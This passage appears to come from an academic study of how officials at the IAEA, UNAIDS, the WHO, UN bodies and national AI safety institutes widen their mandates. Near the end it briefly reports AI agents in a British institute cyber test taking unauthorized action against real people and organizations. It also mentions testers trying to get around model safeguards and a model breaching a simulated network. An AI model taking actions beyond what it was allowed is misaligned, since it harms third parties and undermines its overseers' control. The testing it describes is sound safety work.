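Member states added to the agency's tasks more readily than to its budget. From the mid-1980s until 2003, they let the regular budget rise only with inflation. During those years the agency took on safeguards work in South Africa, much of the former Soviet Union, and the whole of the Argentine and Brazilian nuclear programmes. In 2003, under pressure from the United States, the Board agreed to an increase above inflation, mostly for safeguards. In the early 2020s the regular budget for safeguards was still only around €150 million a year.

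Some governments make voluntary contributions and lend the secretariat experts, laboratories and equipment. This support has helped the secretariat develop new methods, but also gives a few rich countries more influence over which ones it develops.

The agency had so little money that it had good reason to stop inspecting similar facilities equally often in every country. Under Part 1, officials had begun to evaluate each country's nuclear programme as a whole. If they could conclude that a country was hiding nothing, they could safely visit its ordinary power reactors less often. From the early 2000s the secretariat designed inspection plans based on these evaluations for states with Additional Protocols. It later sought to extend this approach, which it called the state-level concept, to all states with safeguards agreements.

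Officials start a state-level plan by identifying how a country could obtain material for a weapon. The country might divert plutonium from a declared store, misuse a declared enrichment plant, or build a secret one. Officials estimate how long each route would take and concentrate inspections on the quickest routes and the most sensitive material. Two countries with identical reactors may therefore receive different numbers of visits.

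### The dispute over the state-level concept

By 2012 Russia was objecting openly, and the General Conference asked the Director General, Yukiya Amano, to explain the concept to the Board. His report in August 2013 did not satisfy the critics. Argentina, Brazil and Iran, among others, shared some of Russia's concerns.

The critics complained that the secretariat had developed a new system without the Board's approval. They also feared that officials would judge countries by their politics and be harsher on those that Western governments distrusted. The use of intelligence increased this risk, since a government could give the agency misleading information about a rival, and the accused country might never see it. Russia, as a nuclear-weapon state, faced few inspections at home, so its objection was mainly about who controlled the agency.

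After a year of consultations, the secretariat issued a much longer supplementary document in August 2014. It listed six factors officials could consider, including a country's technical capabilities, the type of agreement it had signed and its record of cooperation with inspectors. The secretariat also promised that the state-level concept would create no new rights or obligations for states or the agency. The Board took note of the document, and the General Conference welcomed the clarifications. The secretariat kept the concept but had to explain its methods in far more detail than it had planned.

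The promise about rights was accurate, since inspectors still could not enter any place that a country's agreement did not already open to them. But the old method had based the number of inspections mostly on the type of facility and the amount of material in it, while the new one relied more on officials' judgement. The critics had noticed that a mandate can stay the same on paper while the staff gain discretion in how they use it.

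The secretariat has since limited some of that discretion itself. It began revising its procedure in 2019 and finalized it in 2024. The new procedure uses standard estimates of how long a secret plant would take to process a significant quantity of nuclear material, and fixed targets for covering each route. Experts from thirteen countries, including Russia and Brazil, helped with the estimates. By June 2025 the IAEA had written or updated plans under the new method for 45 states, all of which had Additional Protocols and a finding that their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For almost all of them, the expected number of inspections stayed the same or fell.

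The secretariat has moved more slowly where the objections were strongest. In 2025 it was still adapting the method for states without an Additional Protocol. It also continued to assure members that the revised procedure did not change how the secretariat interpreted their rights.

### Iran closes the gates

Russia and its allies tried to limit the secretariat through the Board and the General Conference. Iran has limited it by withholding access, which requires no votes. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and in February 2021 it ended its voluntary application of the protocol. In 2007 it had announced that it would no longer follow the 1992 rule on early notice of new plants, though the agency maintains that a state cannot drop that rule on its own. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, using its right under its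 safeguards agreement to object to individual inspectors.

On 12 June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iranian officials accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation, which took effect on 2 July and required the Supreme National Security Council to approve each inspection. The agency withdrew its remaining inspectors from Iran that week.

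A few inspectors returned in late August to observe refuelling at the Bushehr power plant. In September the Director General, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but UN sanctions came back into force later that month after Britain, France and Germany triggered their return. In November the Board called on Iran to account for its enriched uranium without delay, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. In January 2026 Grossi said that inspectors had visited the declared sites that were not bombed but none of the three that were.

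Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Afterwards, it could no longer verify where that uranium was. The agency's mandate had not changed. The Board had backed the inspectors twice in 2025, and Iran's safeguards agreement was still legally in force. But, as in the five-state example, one government could stop the inspectors without winning a vote, because only Iran could let them into the country.

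Iran also had much less to lose by keeping inspectors out than it once did. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it had accepted unusually intrusive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. By the autumn of 2025, Israel and the United States had bombed Iran, and the sanctions were back.

### An enterprising secretariat or an American project?

On one reading of this history, IAEA officials saw an opportunity after Iraq and used it well. Laura Rockwood, who negotiated the protocol for the agency, partly supports this view. She writes in *Model Additional Protocol* that the protocol's origins predate the discovery of Iraq's programme. Officials drafted almost every proposal the Board discussed, tested the new techniques and kept revising until governments could agree. The political scientist Robert Brown argues that the agency gained authority over states partly because it offered them politically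 neutral expertise that produced results they valued. The North Korean case fits his argument, since the agency found the discrepancy through its own analysis of laboratory samples.

On the other reading, powerful states used the secretariat to get inspections they wanted anyway. The United States supplied the satellite images, lobbied other governments throughout and won over Germany. Rosenthal and colleagues call American leadership "essential" and the secretariat's technical support "a necessary underpinning". Both accounts come from interested parties, because the US Department of Energy paid for the *Review* and Rockwood was the agency's negotiator. But the *Review* draws on the Board's records, which show that the United States asked for more than the secretariat could get, for example on dual-use equipment.

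Governments could evidently agree on intrusive inspections when no secretariat stood to gain from them. They finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, before its inspectorate existed, and it provides for short-notice inspections and rules for managing access to sensitive sites. The comparison with the IAEA is imperfect, because the convention banned a whole class of weapons for everyone, which made its burdens easier to accept than those of a system that treats nuclear-weapon states differently. Still, it suggests that some version of the Additional Protocol was likely after Iraq even without the IAEA's officials, and that the secretariat mainly affected how soon it came and what it contained.

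The officials' influence is easier to see in Part 1, where they decided for themselves what the old agreements allowed and the Board merely noted their plans. Country-wide evaluations grew out of this work, and by 2012 some governments thought the evaluations had gone too far. This was the closest the secretariat came to slippage, but the critics never assembled a Board majority to stop it, and the United States and most European governments supported the concept. Russia could fairly say that the agency was doing something Russia had not agreed to, but not that it was defying its principals as a group.

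## When officials succeed: the three cases compared with the WHO, UNAIDS and UN-wide studies

Of the three bodies, the European Court of Justice gained the most against governments' wishes and the IAEA secretariat the least, with the Commission in between. The table compares them on the points that should matter most if principal-agent theory is right.

| | European Commission | European Court of Justice | IAEA secretariat |
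|---|---|---|---|
| Powers it can use without new consent | Proposing and withdrawing laws, suing governments, issuing some competition directives | Deciding the cases that litigants and national judges bring | Analysing information, sampling where inspectors already have access, planning inspections |
| What states need to override it | Unanimity to take away its treaty powers | Unanimity if a ruling interprets the treaty, otherwise usually a qualified majority and a Commission proposal | A simple majority of the Board, though governors prefer consensus |
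| Information advantage | Small in most treaty talks, larger on subjects that cut across ministries | Small, since governments' own lawyers argued the cases | Large inside declared facilities, small on hidden sites |
| Outside allies | Firms, campaigners, the European Parliament, the Court | National judges, private litigants, the Commission | Few apart from member states |
| What a single state can withhold | Compliance, at the risk of a lawsuit | Compliance, though its own courts may enforce the ruling | Access to its territory, intelligence, money |
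| Outcome | A faster single market with governments' consent, and telecoms directives despite five governments' legal objections | Lasting jurisdiction that governments had opposed | Wider use of old powers, but new rights of access only where each state agreed |

Expertise does not explain the ranking. The IAEA secretariat knew things about nuclear plants that most governments could not find out for themselves, yet it needed their consent for almost everything new. The Court went furthest, though it knew little that governments didn't. Expertise seems to help officials persuade governments, as it did with the single market package. To act against governments' wishes, officials must already hold a power they can use and have some protection from being reversed.

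The voting rule doesn't fully explain that protection either. A simple majority of the IAEA Board could have stopped the state-level concept, but the secretariat kept it because enough governments supported it. The secretariat would lose their protection if those governments changed their minds, whereas the Court can keep a ruling most governments dislike.

The Court's allies are also more useful than the IAEA's. A national judge can order a government to pay a refund, but the IAEA has no ally inside Iran who can let its inspectors into a site.

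Three cases cannot show which of these differences matters most, because the Court and the IAEA differ in almost every row. Other organizations combine the same features differently, which helps to separate the effects of each.

### Opponents asked to design UNAIDS

The officials who designed the UN's joint AIDS programme had no treaty power or protective voting rule to rely on. In *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012), Johnson and Urpelainen use the case to explain why states sometimes give a lot of freedom to officials who openly disagree with them.

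In 1986 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up an AIDS programme, when many governments knew little about the disease and were reluctant to discuss it. The programme raised $37 million in 1987 on top of the WHO's regular budget. By 1990 it had agreements to set up national programmes in 155 of the WHO's 166 member states. UNICEF, UNESCO, the World Bank, the UN Development Programme and the UN Population Fund also started their own AIDS programmes.

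By 1993 donors such as Sweden, the Netherlands and the United States were tired of paying for six separate programmes and wanted a single body to take over. Officials at all six organizations opposed this, since they would lose money and control over their work. The donors threatened to stop funding the programmes, but the officials knew that a new body would need their staff, medical knowledge and contacts in affected countries. The donors then let the six organizations design the new body through a joint committee. Peter Piot, a WHO official, chaired the committee and became the first director of the Joint UN Programme on HIV/AIDS (UNAIDS), which began work in 1996.

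The officials wanted to choose the board themselves and let it control spending and hiring. They did not get that, but each of the six organizations received a permanent seat on the board, while governments rotated through 22 seats. Another five seats went to civil society groups, which Johnson and Urpelainen describe as a first for a UN governing board. Only the governments could vote, so the organizations could speak at board meetings but could not block decisions.

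Johnson and Urpelainen's model begins with a state, or a coalition of states, facing a new problem that no existing organization handles well. The state can leave things as they are, design a new organization alone, or ask officials of existing organizations for help. If it asks for help, it must decide how much discretion to give them. The officials know more about what will work, but the job takes time from their other duties, and the new body may take over some of their tasks. If they make little effort, the new body will work no better than one the state designed alone. Discretion lets the officials apply their knowledge and gives them a reason to make the effort.

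A simplified example shows how opponents can end up with more freedom. Suppose the existing arrangement is at 0 on a scale of reform, the donors want 10 and the officials want 4. For the officials, the effort of helping is as bad as moving 2 points further from their ideal. If they refuse, the reform fails and the arrangement stays at 0, which is 4 points from their ideal. If they help with the donors' version, they end up 6 points from their ideal and bear the effort as well, so they refuse. They will only help with a design below 6.

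If the officials want 3, they disagree with the donors even more and will help only with a design below 4, which is nearly their own plan. If they want only 1, no design is worth the effort to them, and the donors have to manage without their help.

Johnson and Urpelainen expect this pattern only when officials want less change than states do and helping takes a lot of effort. If helping takes little effort, the officials can't credibly threaten to hold back, and states give more freedom to officials who agree with them, as principal-agent theory normally predicts. States also don't need to win over officials who want more change than states do, because those officials will work hard anyway. States restrict them to stop them from going too far.

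Two other cases illustrate these exceptions. In late 1973 Arab oil producers stopped exports to the United States and the Netherlands. The Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), a group of industrialized countries, administered an oil stockpile but could not release any oil because that required unanimity and France and Britain withheld their approval. In 1974 most members got around the unanimity rule by founding a separate body, the International Energy Agency. OECD staff also wanted the new agency, which would not take over their work. They helped design it and secured the right of the OECD's Secretary-General to nominate its director.

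In the Caribbean, the officials wanted more change than some of the states did. Around 1980, staff of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) drew up a plan of more than 60 projects to combat marine pollution. The United States paid about a third of UNEP's $40 million budget and thought its staff were exceeding their role. The Reagan administration proposed ending the US contribution and eventually reduced it. UNEP stayed in the negotiations, but governments examined its suggestions closely, and the convention they signed in 1983 lacked the specific targets UNEP had wanted.

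Donors threatened the funding of both UNEP and the six AIDS organizations, but with different results. The United States could do without most of what UNEP was offering, while the AIDS donors needed the organizations' cooperation to get what they wanted. Each of the six also had different expertise, so the donors could not easily replace an unwilling organization with a more willing one.

UNAIDS is a mixed result for the officials under the three-part test. Donors started the change, and the WHO lost its leading role on AIDS. But the officials shaped the new body in ways the donors probably would not have chosen, and gave their organizations a permanent place in it.

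The UNAIDS case is weaker evidence for the model than it first appears. It is the only case that tests the surprising prediction directly. Johnson and Urpelainen also infer what the officials wanted, and how burdensome helping was for them, from the same events the model is supposed to explain. Many of the quotations come from a history that UNAIDS itself published in 2008.

### How often officials help to design new organizations

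Johnson and Urpelainen took a random sample of 180 organizations from the *Yearbook of International Organizations* and found that staff of existing organizations had taken part in founding about 65% of them.

Far fewer of the founding histories show that officials influenced the design. States created about 65 of the 180 organizations on their own. In about 80 cases, Johnson and Urpelainen recorded officials as giving only support, such as secretarial services for the negotiations. In about 35, or one in five, they found evidence that officials contributed to the design. The true number may be higher, because Johnson and Urpelainen assumed officials gave only support whenever they could not tell from their sources how much the officials had done.

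The organizations that states created alone tended to be forums for discussion, which need little specialist knowledge. This supports the idea that states involve officials for their expertise. But the sample includes only organizations that states founded, so it leaves out any plans they dropped because the officials they needed would not help.

### Taking back control at the WHO and the Commission

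Officials can also gain influence and then lose it when states react. Heldt compares two such conflicts in *Regaining control of errant agents?* (2017), one at the WHO and one at the Commission.

In the 1980s the WHO secretariat promoted health programmes that treated social development as a reason for funding, as many developing countries wanted. The United States thought the WHO was exceeding its mandate. The Reagan administration gave the World Bank more money for health than the WHO's annual budget. Donors also moved money from the WHO's regular budget to voluntary contributions, which they could reserve for particular programmes. These contributions rose from 40% of the WHO's budget in 1980 to more than 70% by 2011. The WHO's permanent staff fell from 4,693 in 1991 to 3,846 in 1998.

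Heldt still concludes that states failed to regain control, mainly because the WHO was fragmented. It had six regional offices and about 150 country offices. Each region's governments elected their own director, whom the membership as a whole could not easily dismiss. In the 1990s headquarters had little information about how these offices spent their money. The African office refused to give the WHO's external auditor information she requested, and she resigned. When UN inspectors recommended reforms in 2001, the secretariat agreed to only a third of them.

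Budget cuts also became less effective once the WHO had other sources of money. In 2014 the Gates Foundation contributed $256 million, compared with $300 million from the United States. The permanent staff had by then grown to more than 6,000.

The conflict at the Commission was much shorter. In May and June 2015 the Greek government was running out of money, and eurozone governments were refusing further loans until it accepted their conditions. Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, began discussing a bridge loan with the Greek prime minister. The money would have come from the €60 billion fund of 2010, which governments had since agreed to wind up. Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, accused the Commission of exceeding its mandate, and the Netherlands and Finland supported him. Schäuble called for a narrower role for the Commission, and the Dutch government promised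 to take up the issue when it chaired the Council in 2016.

Heldt argues that governments regained control because they could monitor the Commission closely and threaten it credibly. Commission officials reported regularly to the finance ministers and their working groups, so governments could oversee them directly ("police patrols"). At the WHO, governments relied mostly on outside auditors and other third parties to alert them to problems ("fire alarms"). The Commission's economic department was also centralized, so officials in Greece answered to headquarters in Brussels rather than to a regional office with its own political support.

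The governments won only a partial victory in the Commission case. They threatened to take powers away but did not. In July 2015, once Greece had accepted their terms for a new rescue programme, the Council approved a bridge loan of about €7 billion from the same fund. The governments had kept control of the decision, but they adopted a version of the policy they had objected to.

It is also debatable whether the WHO of the 1980s had escaped the control of its member states as a group. Developing countries made up most of the membership and wanted the policies that the United States disliked. The United States withheld funds on its own, and the members as a whole did not overrule the secretariat.

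The comparison cannot isolate the effect of monitoring. Heldt chose the two cases because they were similar in fragmentation and available sanctions, but then describes the WHO as more fragmented and harder to sanction. Either difference could explain the result. The study explains more convincingly why cuts and inspections at headquarters had so little effect on the WHO's regional offices.

### Two paths to slack in sixteen UN institutions

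Heldt and colleagues looked for more general patterns across sixteen UN institutions. They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that reliably occur with an outcome. It allows for several routes to the same outcome, and for conditions that matter only alongside others. For example, a vague mandate might lead to slack only where officials also choose their own staff, and an average effect across all organizations could hide this.

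The researchers coded 23 reports by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit for four features: whether the secretariat or the member states controlled staffing, how much access outside groups had, how far managers delegated authority within the organization, and how vague the mandate was. They gave each organization a score between 0 and 1 for each feature.

The slack score depended on how many types of sanction or extra monitoring states had imposed. One type usually scored 0.3, two scored 0.7, and three or more scored 1. The sample had seventeen cases because the researchers counted the UN's tourism organization twice, before and after a reorganization.

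Four features that are each either present or absent make sixteen possible combinations, of which ten occurred in the sample. Heldt and colleagues kept the combinations that were almost always accompanied by slack, then removed any feature that made no difference to the result. This left two paths:

- The secretariat controls staffing, and outside groups have wide access. Examples are the WHO and the International Labour Organization (ILO).
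- The secretariat controls staffing, managers delegate a lot of authority internally, and the mandate is vague. Examples are the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, and the World Intellectual Property Organization.

These two paths cover nine of the eleven cases of slack. Staffing is part of both, which fits Cortell and Peterson's point about staff on loan from governments. Outside groups can give officials information and support that do not come from member states. Internal delegation lets the head of an organization blame its departments when something goes wrong.

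The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) was the only organization that controlled its own staffing but showed little slack. In the year to June 2001 it issued 6,477 short-term contracts, almost twice the number of its regular staff. People who leave after a few months have little time to develop a common outlook. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime received the highest score for slack even though donors had considerable control over its staffing. It had all three of the other features.

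The IAEA scored only 0.3 for slack. It had a precise mandate, centralized management and staffing rules that favoured member states. This fits the history of the Additional Protocol, in which the secretariat sought consent for most of what it wanted. But the low score does little to explain the inspection methods that the Board only noted and did not punish.

The study's measure of slack also includes shirking and poor management, so it is not specific to growing mandates. UNCTAD scored 1, the maximum, although the inspectors' report described mismanagement and inattentive member states, not an organization taking on new powers. The two paths are therefore better evidence of where states will be dissatisfied than of where officials will expand their authority.

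### Does more control mean less slack?

Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024), in *More control–less agency slack?*, dispute the idea that states can prevent slack by tightening their control. They measured states' control and officials' own inclinations separately in eight international organizations, and found that officials were not always obedient under strict control or disobedient under loose control.

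*Delegation and Stewardship in International Organizations* (Jankauskas 2021) includes an earlier version of the study with detailed scores. The control score covers matters such as who receives evaluations, how often the governing board meets, who appoints senior staff and how much money donors earmark. The behaviour score, based on 131 interviews with staff, measures how actively officials look for new problems, seek outside support, promote their own policies and use their formal powers strategically. Both scores can range from 0 to 6. The table gives approximate totals for four of the organizations.

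| Organization | States' control | Officials' entrepreneurial behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| UN refugee agency (UNHCR) | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| ILO | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | 4.9 | 5.5 |

UNHCR and the ILO fit the usual expectation fairly well, but NATO and the IMF do not. NATO's staff faced the loosest control of all eight organizations and still mostly waited for governments to make requests. The IMF's board meets several times a week and has a say in senior appointments. Even so, one IMF official said that staff sometimes deliver papers on major policies late, so that the board has little choice but to follow the management's approach.

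These results are good evidence that officials differ in what they want to do, as Hodson's study of the Commission also suggested, but they do not show that control is useless. The interviews measured how entrepreneurial officials were, not how often they defied their principals, and governments may welcome staff who notice new problems early. Jankauskas and his co-authors expect only occasional slack at the IMF but substantial slack at UNHCR, which implies that control still restrains ambitious officials. States may also respond to ambitious officials by supervising them more closely, in which case strict control and ambitious staff would often occur together even where the control works.

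The ILO and the FAO appear in both this study and the one of sixteen UN institutions, and the two studies' measures rank them in opposite order. The ILO had the least entrepreneurial staff of the eight organizations, but Heldt and colleagues gave it 0.7 for slack because states had strengthened its monitoring. The FAO's staff were fairly entrepreneurial, scoring 4.5, but it received only 0.3 for slack. The studies used evidence from different years, so some of the difference may reflect real change. But the difference also suggests that states' reactions are a poor guide to what officials are trying to do.

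The studies agree more closely on the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency. Jankauskas concluded from interviews with its staff and member states that governments trusted its officials and supervised them informally. Heldt and colleagues found no sign of slack there, although outside groups had wide access and managers had delegated a lot of authority. Trust spares governments the effort of close supervision, but it may also help officials who want to expand their mandate.

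### The bias towards famous successes

Moravcsik's objection to studying only successful negotiations applies to other organizations too. Scholars mostly write about the Court, the single market and UNAIDS because something unusual happened there. If ten secretariats have expert staff and a vague mandate but only one expands, a study of that one alone will make expertise and vagueness look much more powerful than they are.

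The larger studies reduce this problem but do not remove it. Johnson and Urpelainen chose their 180 organizations at random, but they studied how each was founded, not whether its mandate later grew. Heldt and colleagues included every UN institution with a suitable inspection report, whatever its record, but they could see only the slack that states reacted to. Nobody has yet assembled a random sample of attempts by officials to gain new powers, including proposals they dropped after an ambassador objected in private. Without one, we cannot say how often such attempts succeed.

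### Conditions for expansion

The cases and studies suggest six conditions that make officials more likely to widen a mandate. Not all of them are necessary. The Court widened its mandate without much of an information advantage, and the IAEA secretariat did so even though individual states could keep its inspectors out.

1. Officials can act under powers they already hold, and states cannot easily reverse them. The evidence is strong for the EU but limited elsewhere.
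2. Enough influential states want the change or will at least tolerate it. The evidence is strong, since this was true of most of the successes, although the Court's early rulings are an important exception.
3. States need knowledge or contacts that they cannot easily get without the officials. The evidence is moderate. UNAIDS and the single market support it, but European governments managed without such help in the other four negotiations that Moravcsik studied.
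4. The officials have allies who can enforce their decisions or pay for their work without governments' approval. The evidence is strong for the Court and its national judges, but only suggestive for the WHO and its private donors.
5. No single state can withhold something essential. The evidence is strong that such a state can stop or limit officials, as Iran and North Korea did with inspectors and the United States did with UNEP.
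6. The officials want a wider mandate. The evidence is moderate and comes mainly from interviews and from the Commission's restraint in the financial crisis.

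## AI safety institutes as possible entrepreneurs

AI safety institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before the developer releases them. Testers might tell a model to break into a simulated company network, ask it for help with a biological weapon, or try to get around the safeguards that should make it refuse. Britain and the United States founded the first two institutes in November 2023, and other governments soon followed.

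Most institutes belong to a single national government. With only one principal, they lack the protection that the Commission and the IAEA get from disagreement among their member states. If an institute does more than its government wants, the government can reverse the change, provided it notices and thinks the correction is worth the effort. An institute may still have some protection when ministers, parliament and other departments disagree.

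Most institutes also have no legal right to access the models they want to test, so they need the developer's permission. The EU AI Office is the main exception.

A national institute could still widen its mandate at home by taking on new tasks, such as setting standards for companies. It could also expand abroad by writing tests for other governments or giving them technical advice, and so do part of the work of an international secretariat before states have agreed to create one.

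### The British and US institutes compared

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no legal power to make companies share their models without new legislation, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Instead it relies on voluntary arrangements. By the end of 2025 the British government had signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that included commitments to work with AISI, and AISI had agreed a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covered shared data.

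AISI is large for a body of this kind. DSIT (2026) reported that AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models. The Greek news site reporter.gr reported that the government allotted AISI £240 million in 2025 and that its annual budget is about £66 million (*«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*). The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the government did not announce how much of this would go to AISI.

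The US institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), reported that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director since then.

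Like AISI, the US centre tests models under voluntary agreements. In 2026 it signed new ones, covering tests before and after release, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Directorate of a government department, with no power to compel developers | Part of NIST; began under an executive order that President Trump has revoked |
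| Annual budget | About £66 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | "Tiny", according to the Associated Press, with no permanent director |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements, mostly with foreign companies | Voluntary agreements, mostly with companies under its own government's jurisdiction |

The last row is more important than it looks in the table. The US centre has much less money, but the leading American developers have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the US government. Britain has more testers but less influence over the companies whose models they need to test.

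### How governments redirected them

In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

Ministers narrowed the AI Security Institute's mandate less than its new name suggested, and mostly in peripheral areas. Its first technical results, in 2024, already focused on cyber, chemical and biological risks, on models that act autonomously, and on how well safeguards work. A month after the renaming, the institute set out its approach to misuse and to loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

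Trump revoked the executive order behind the US AI Safety Institute within a week of returning to office. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, converted the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "censorship and regulations" had been justified as national security for too long, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

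The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers, though it renegotiated earlier ones to match Lutnick's directives, and it continued to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new tasks included looking for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign models and opposing what the administration considered excessive regulation abroad. By March 2026, the centre's priorities included spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026).

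The US institute had also organized a consortium on responsible AI development. In May 2026 NIST shifted the consortium's focus to AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups working on measurement and evaluation. Much of the technical work could continue under the new focus.

The centre's latest name probably comes from a presidential order. In September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The centre was using the name by mid-October.

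The White House has also taken a closer interest in running the centre. In October, The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, citing an official there. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarizes the report, which also said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that this will let politicians alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others hope it will bring the centre more money and attention.

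The centre's public evaluations seem to have stopped around the same time. In August members of Congress began asking why it no longer published its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in November the Associated Press wrote that it had stopped publishing its research. It still issued guidance under its new name on preparing for incidents during training and testing. But a government can apparently reduce the number of test results an institute publishes without closing it or changing the law.

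These changes used several of the controls that states have over international bodies, including appointments, new instructions and closer supervision, but a single government can use them more easily. Russia spent years trying to assemble support against the IAEA's state-level concept, while a US commerce secretary could give CAISI a new purpose in one announcement. CAISI did gain tasks, particularly on foreign models, but its principal wanted it to have them.

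### An international network without a secretariat

The institutes have worked together since November 2024, originally as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members, which first met in San Francisco, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

The network's main joint activity has been testing. In its first exercise, institutes from Britain, Singapore and the United States ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download. A downloadable model is convenient for joint testing because the institutes can share access without a company's permission. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In later exercises, the network tested models in several languages and examined AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

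Pairs of members can do more sensitive work. The British and US institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Only two months later, Washington reportedly asked that new American models be kept from the British institute.

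In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Like the British and US institutes before it, the network dropped "safety" from its name. According to the AI Security Institute, its members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on good testing practice.

The network seems to have no staff, budget or voting rules of its own. National institutes do its work and announce the results on their own websites. It can publish a list of recommended practices, but members are not obliged to follow them.

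The network of institutes is closer to a forum than to an agent, because states have given it no authority to expand and it has no officials of its own. As coordinator, AISI can suggest topics, circulate drafts and convene the other institutes, which may give it some influence over the methods they adopt. The Commission had a similar opportunity in its expert groups, but it could turn the ideas it tested there into legal proposals, whereas AISI depends on the other institutes finding its ideas useful.

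### What could count as entrepreneurship

The clearest candidate is Inspect, AISI's software for testing AI models. It provides a common way to give a model tasks, let it use tools and score the results. AISI released it for anyone to use, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted it, including some in the United States. DSIT calls it "an international reference point for AI evaluations".

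Shared software can give its makers influence over what other testers measure. If Inspect makes one kind of cyber test easy to run and another difficult, the easier test may become the usual evidence of whether a model is dangerous. Barnett and Finnemore attribute similar authority to officials who define categories. Other institutes can write their own tests in Inspect or switch to different software, which limits this influence.

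Inspect meets two parts of the three-part test, since AISI's staff started it and it has lasted so far. It is doubtful that it led other governments to do more than they would have done anyway, because they had already decided to test models and needed a tool for it. Inspect saved them time and made their results easier to compare, and AISI gained influence but no new power over anyone.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to use this position to build up Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for others. AISI could turn Inspect into an industry standard and help the government specify which checks it needs for critical infrastructure. They acknowledge that this would go beyond AISI's role as a research body and would need a deliberate political decision to widen its mandate. If ministers made that decision after AISI's staff had argued for it, that would be entrepreneurship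 without slack.

#### Published evaluations and advice

Published evaluations are a second candidate. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compiles two years of test results for the public. The institute has also disclosed its own failure in a cyber test, during which AI agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

A more recent AISI evaluation used Zero Energy, a simulated corporate network that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke through it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and the testers had removed the usual safeguards against helping with attacks. AISI nevertheless warned that the results probably understated what the models could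 do.

Publishing such results can change what governments think they need. AISI's staff choose many of the tests and explain what the results mean, and few ministers could check their judgement without help from other specialists. But the US centre's silence shows that an institute can keep publishing only while its government permits it. AISI's reports pass the first part of the test, and whether they pass the other two depends on what ministers do with them.

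The best evidence that safety institutes influence ministers comes from November 2026. AISI's two directors briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter, which the institute published at his request (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors warned that AI systems capable of improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", and that existing safety techniques might not work on much more capable systems. Burnham quoted their conclusions to a parliamentary committee on 30 November (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

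The same day, he announced that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and offer AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI would also publish details of proposed international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). These are new international tasks for a national institute, but the government assigned them, so AISI did not need to take them on without permission.

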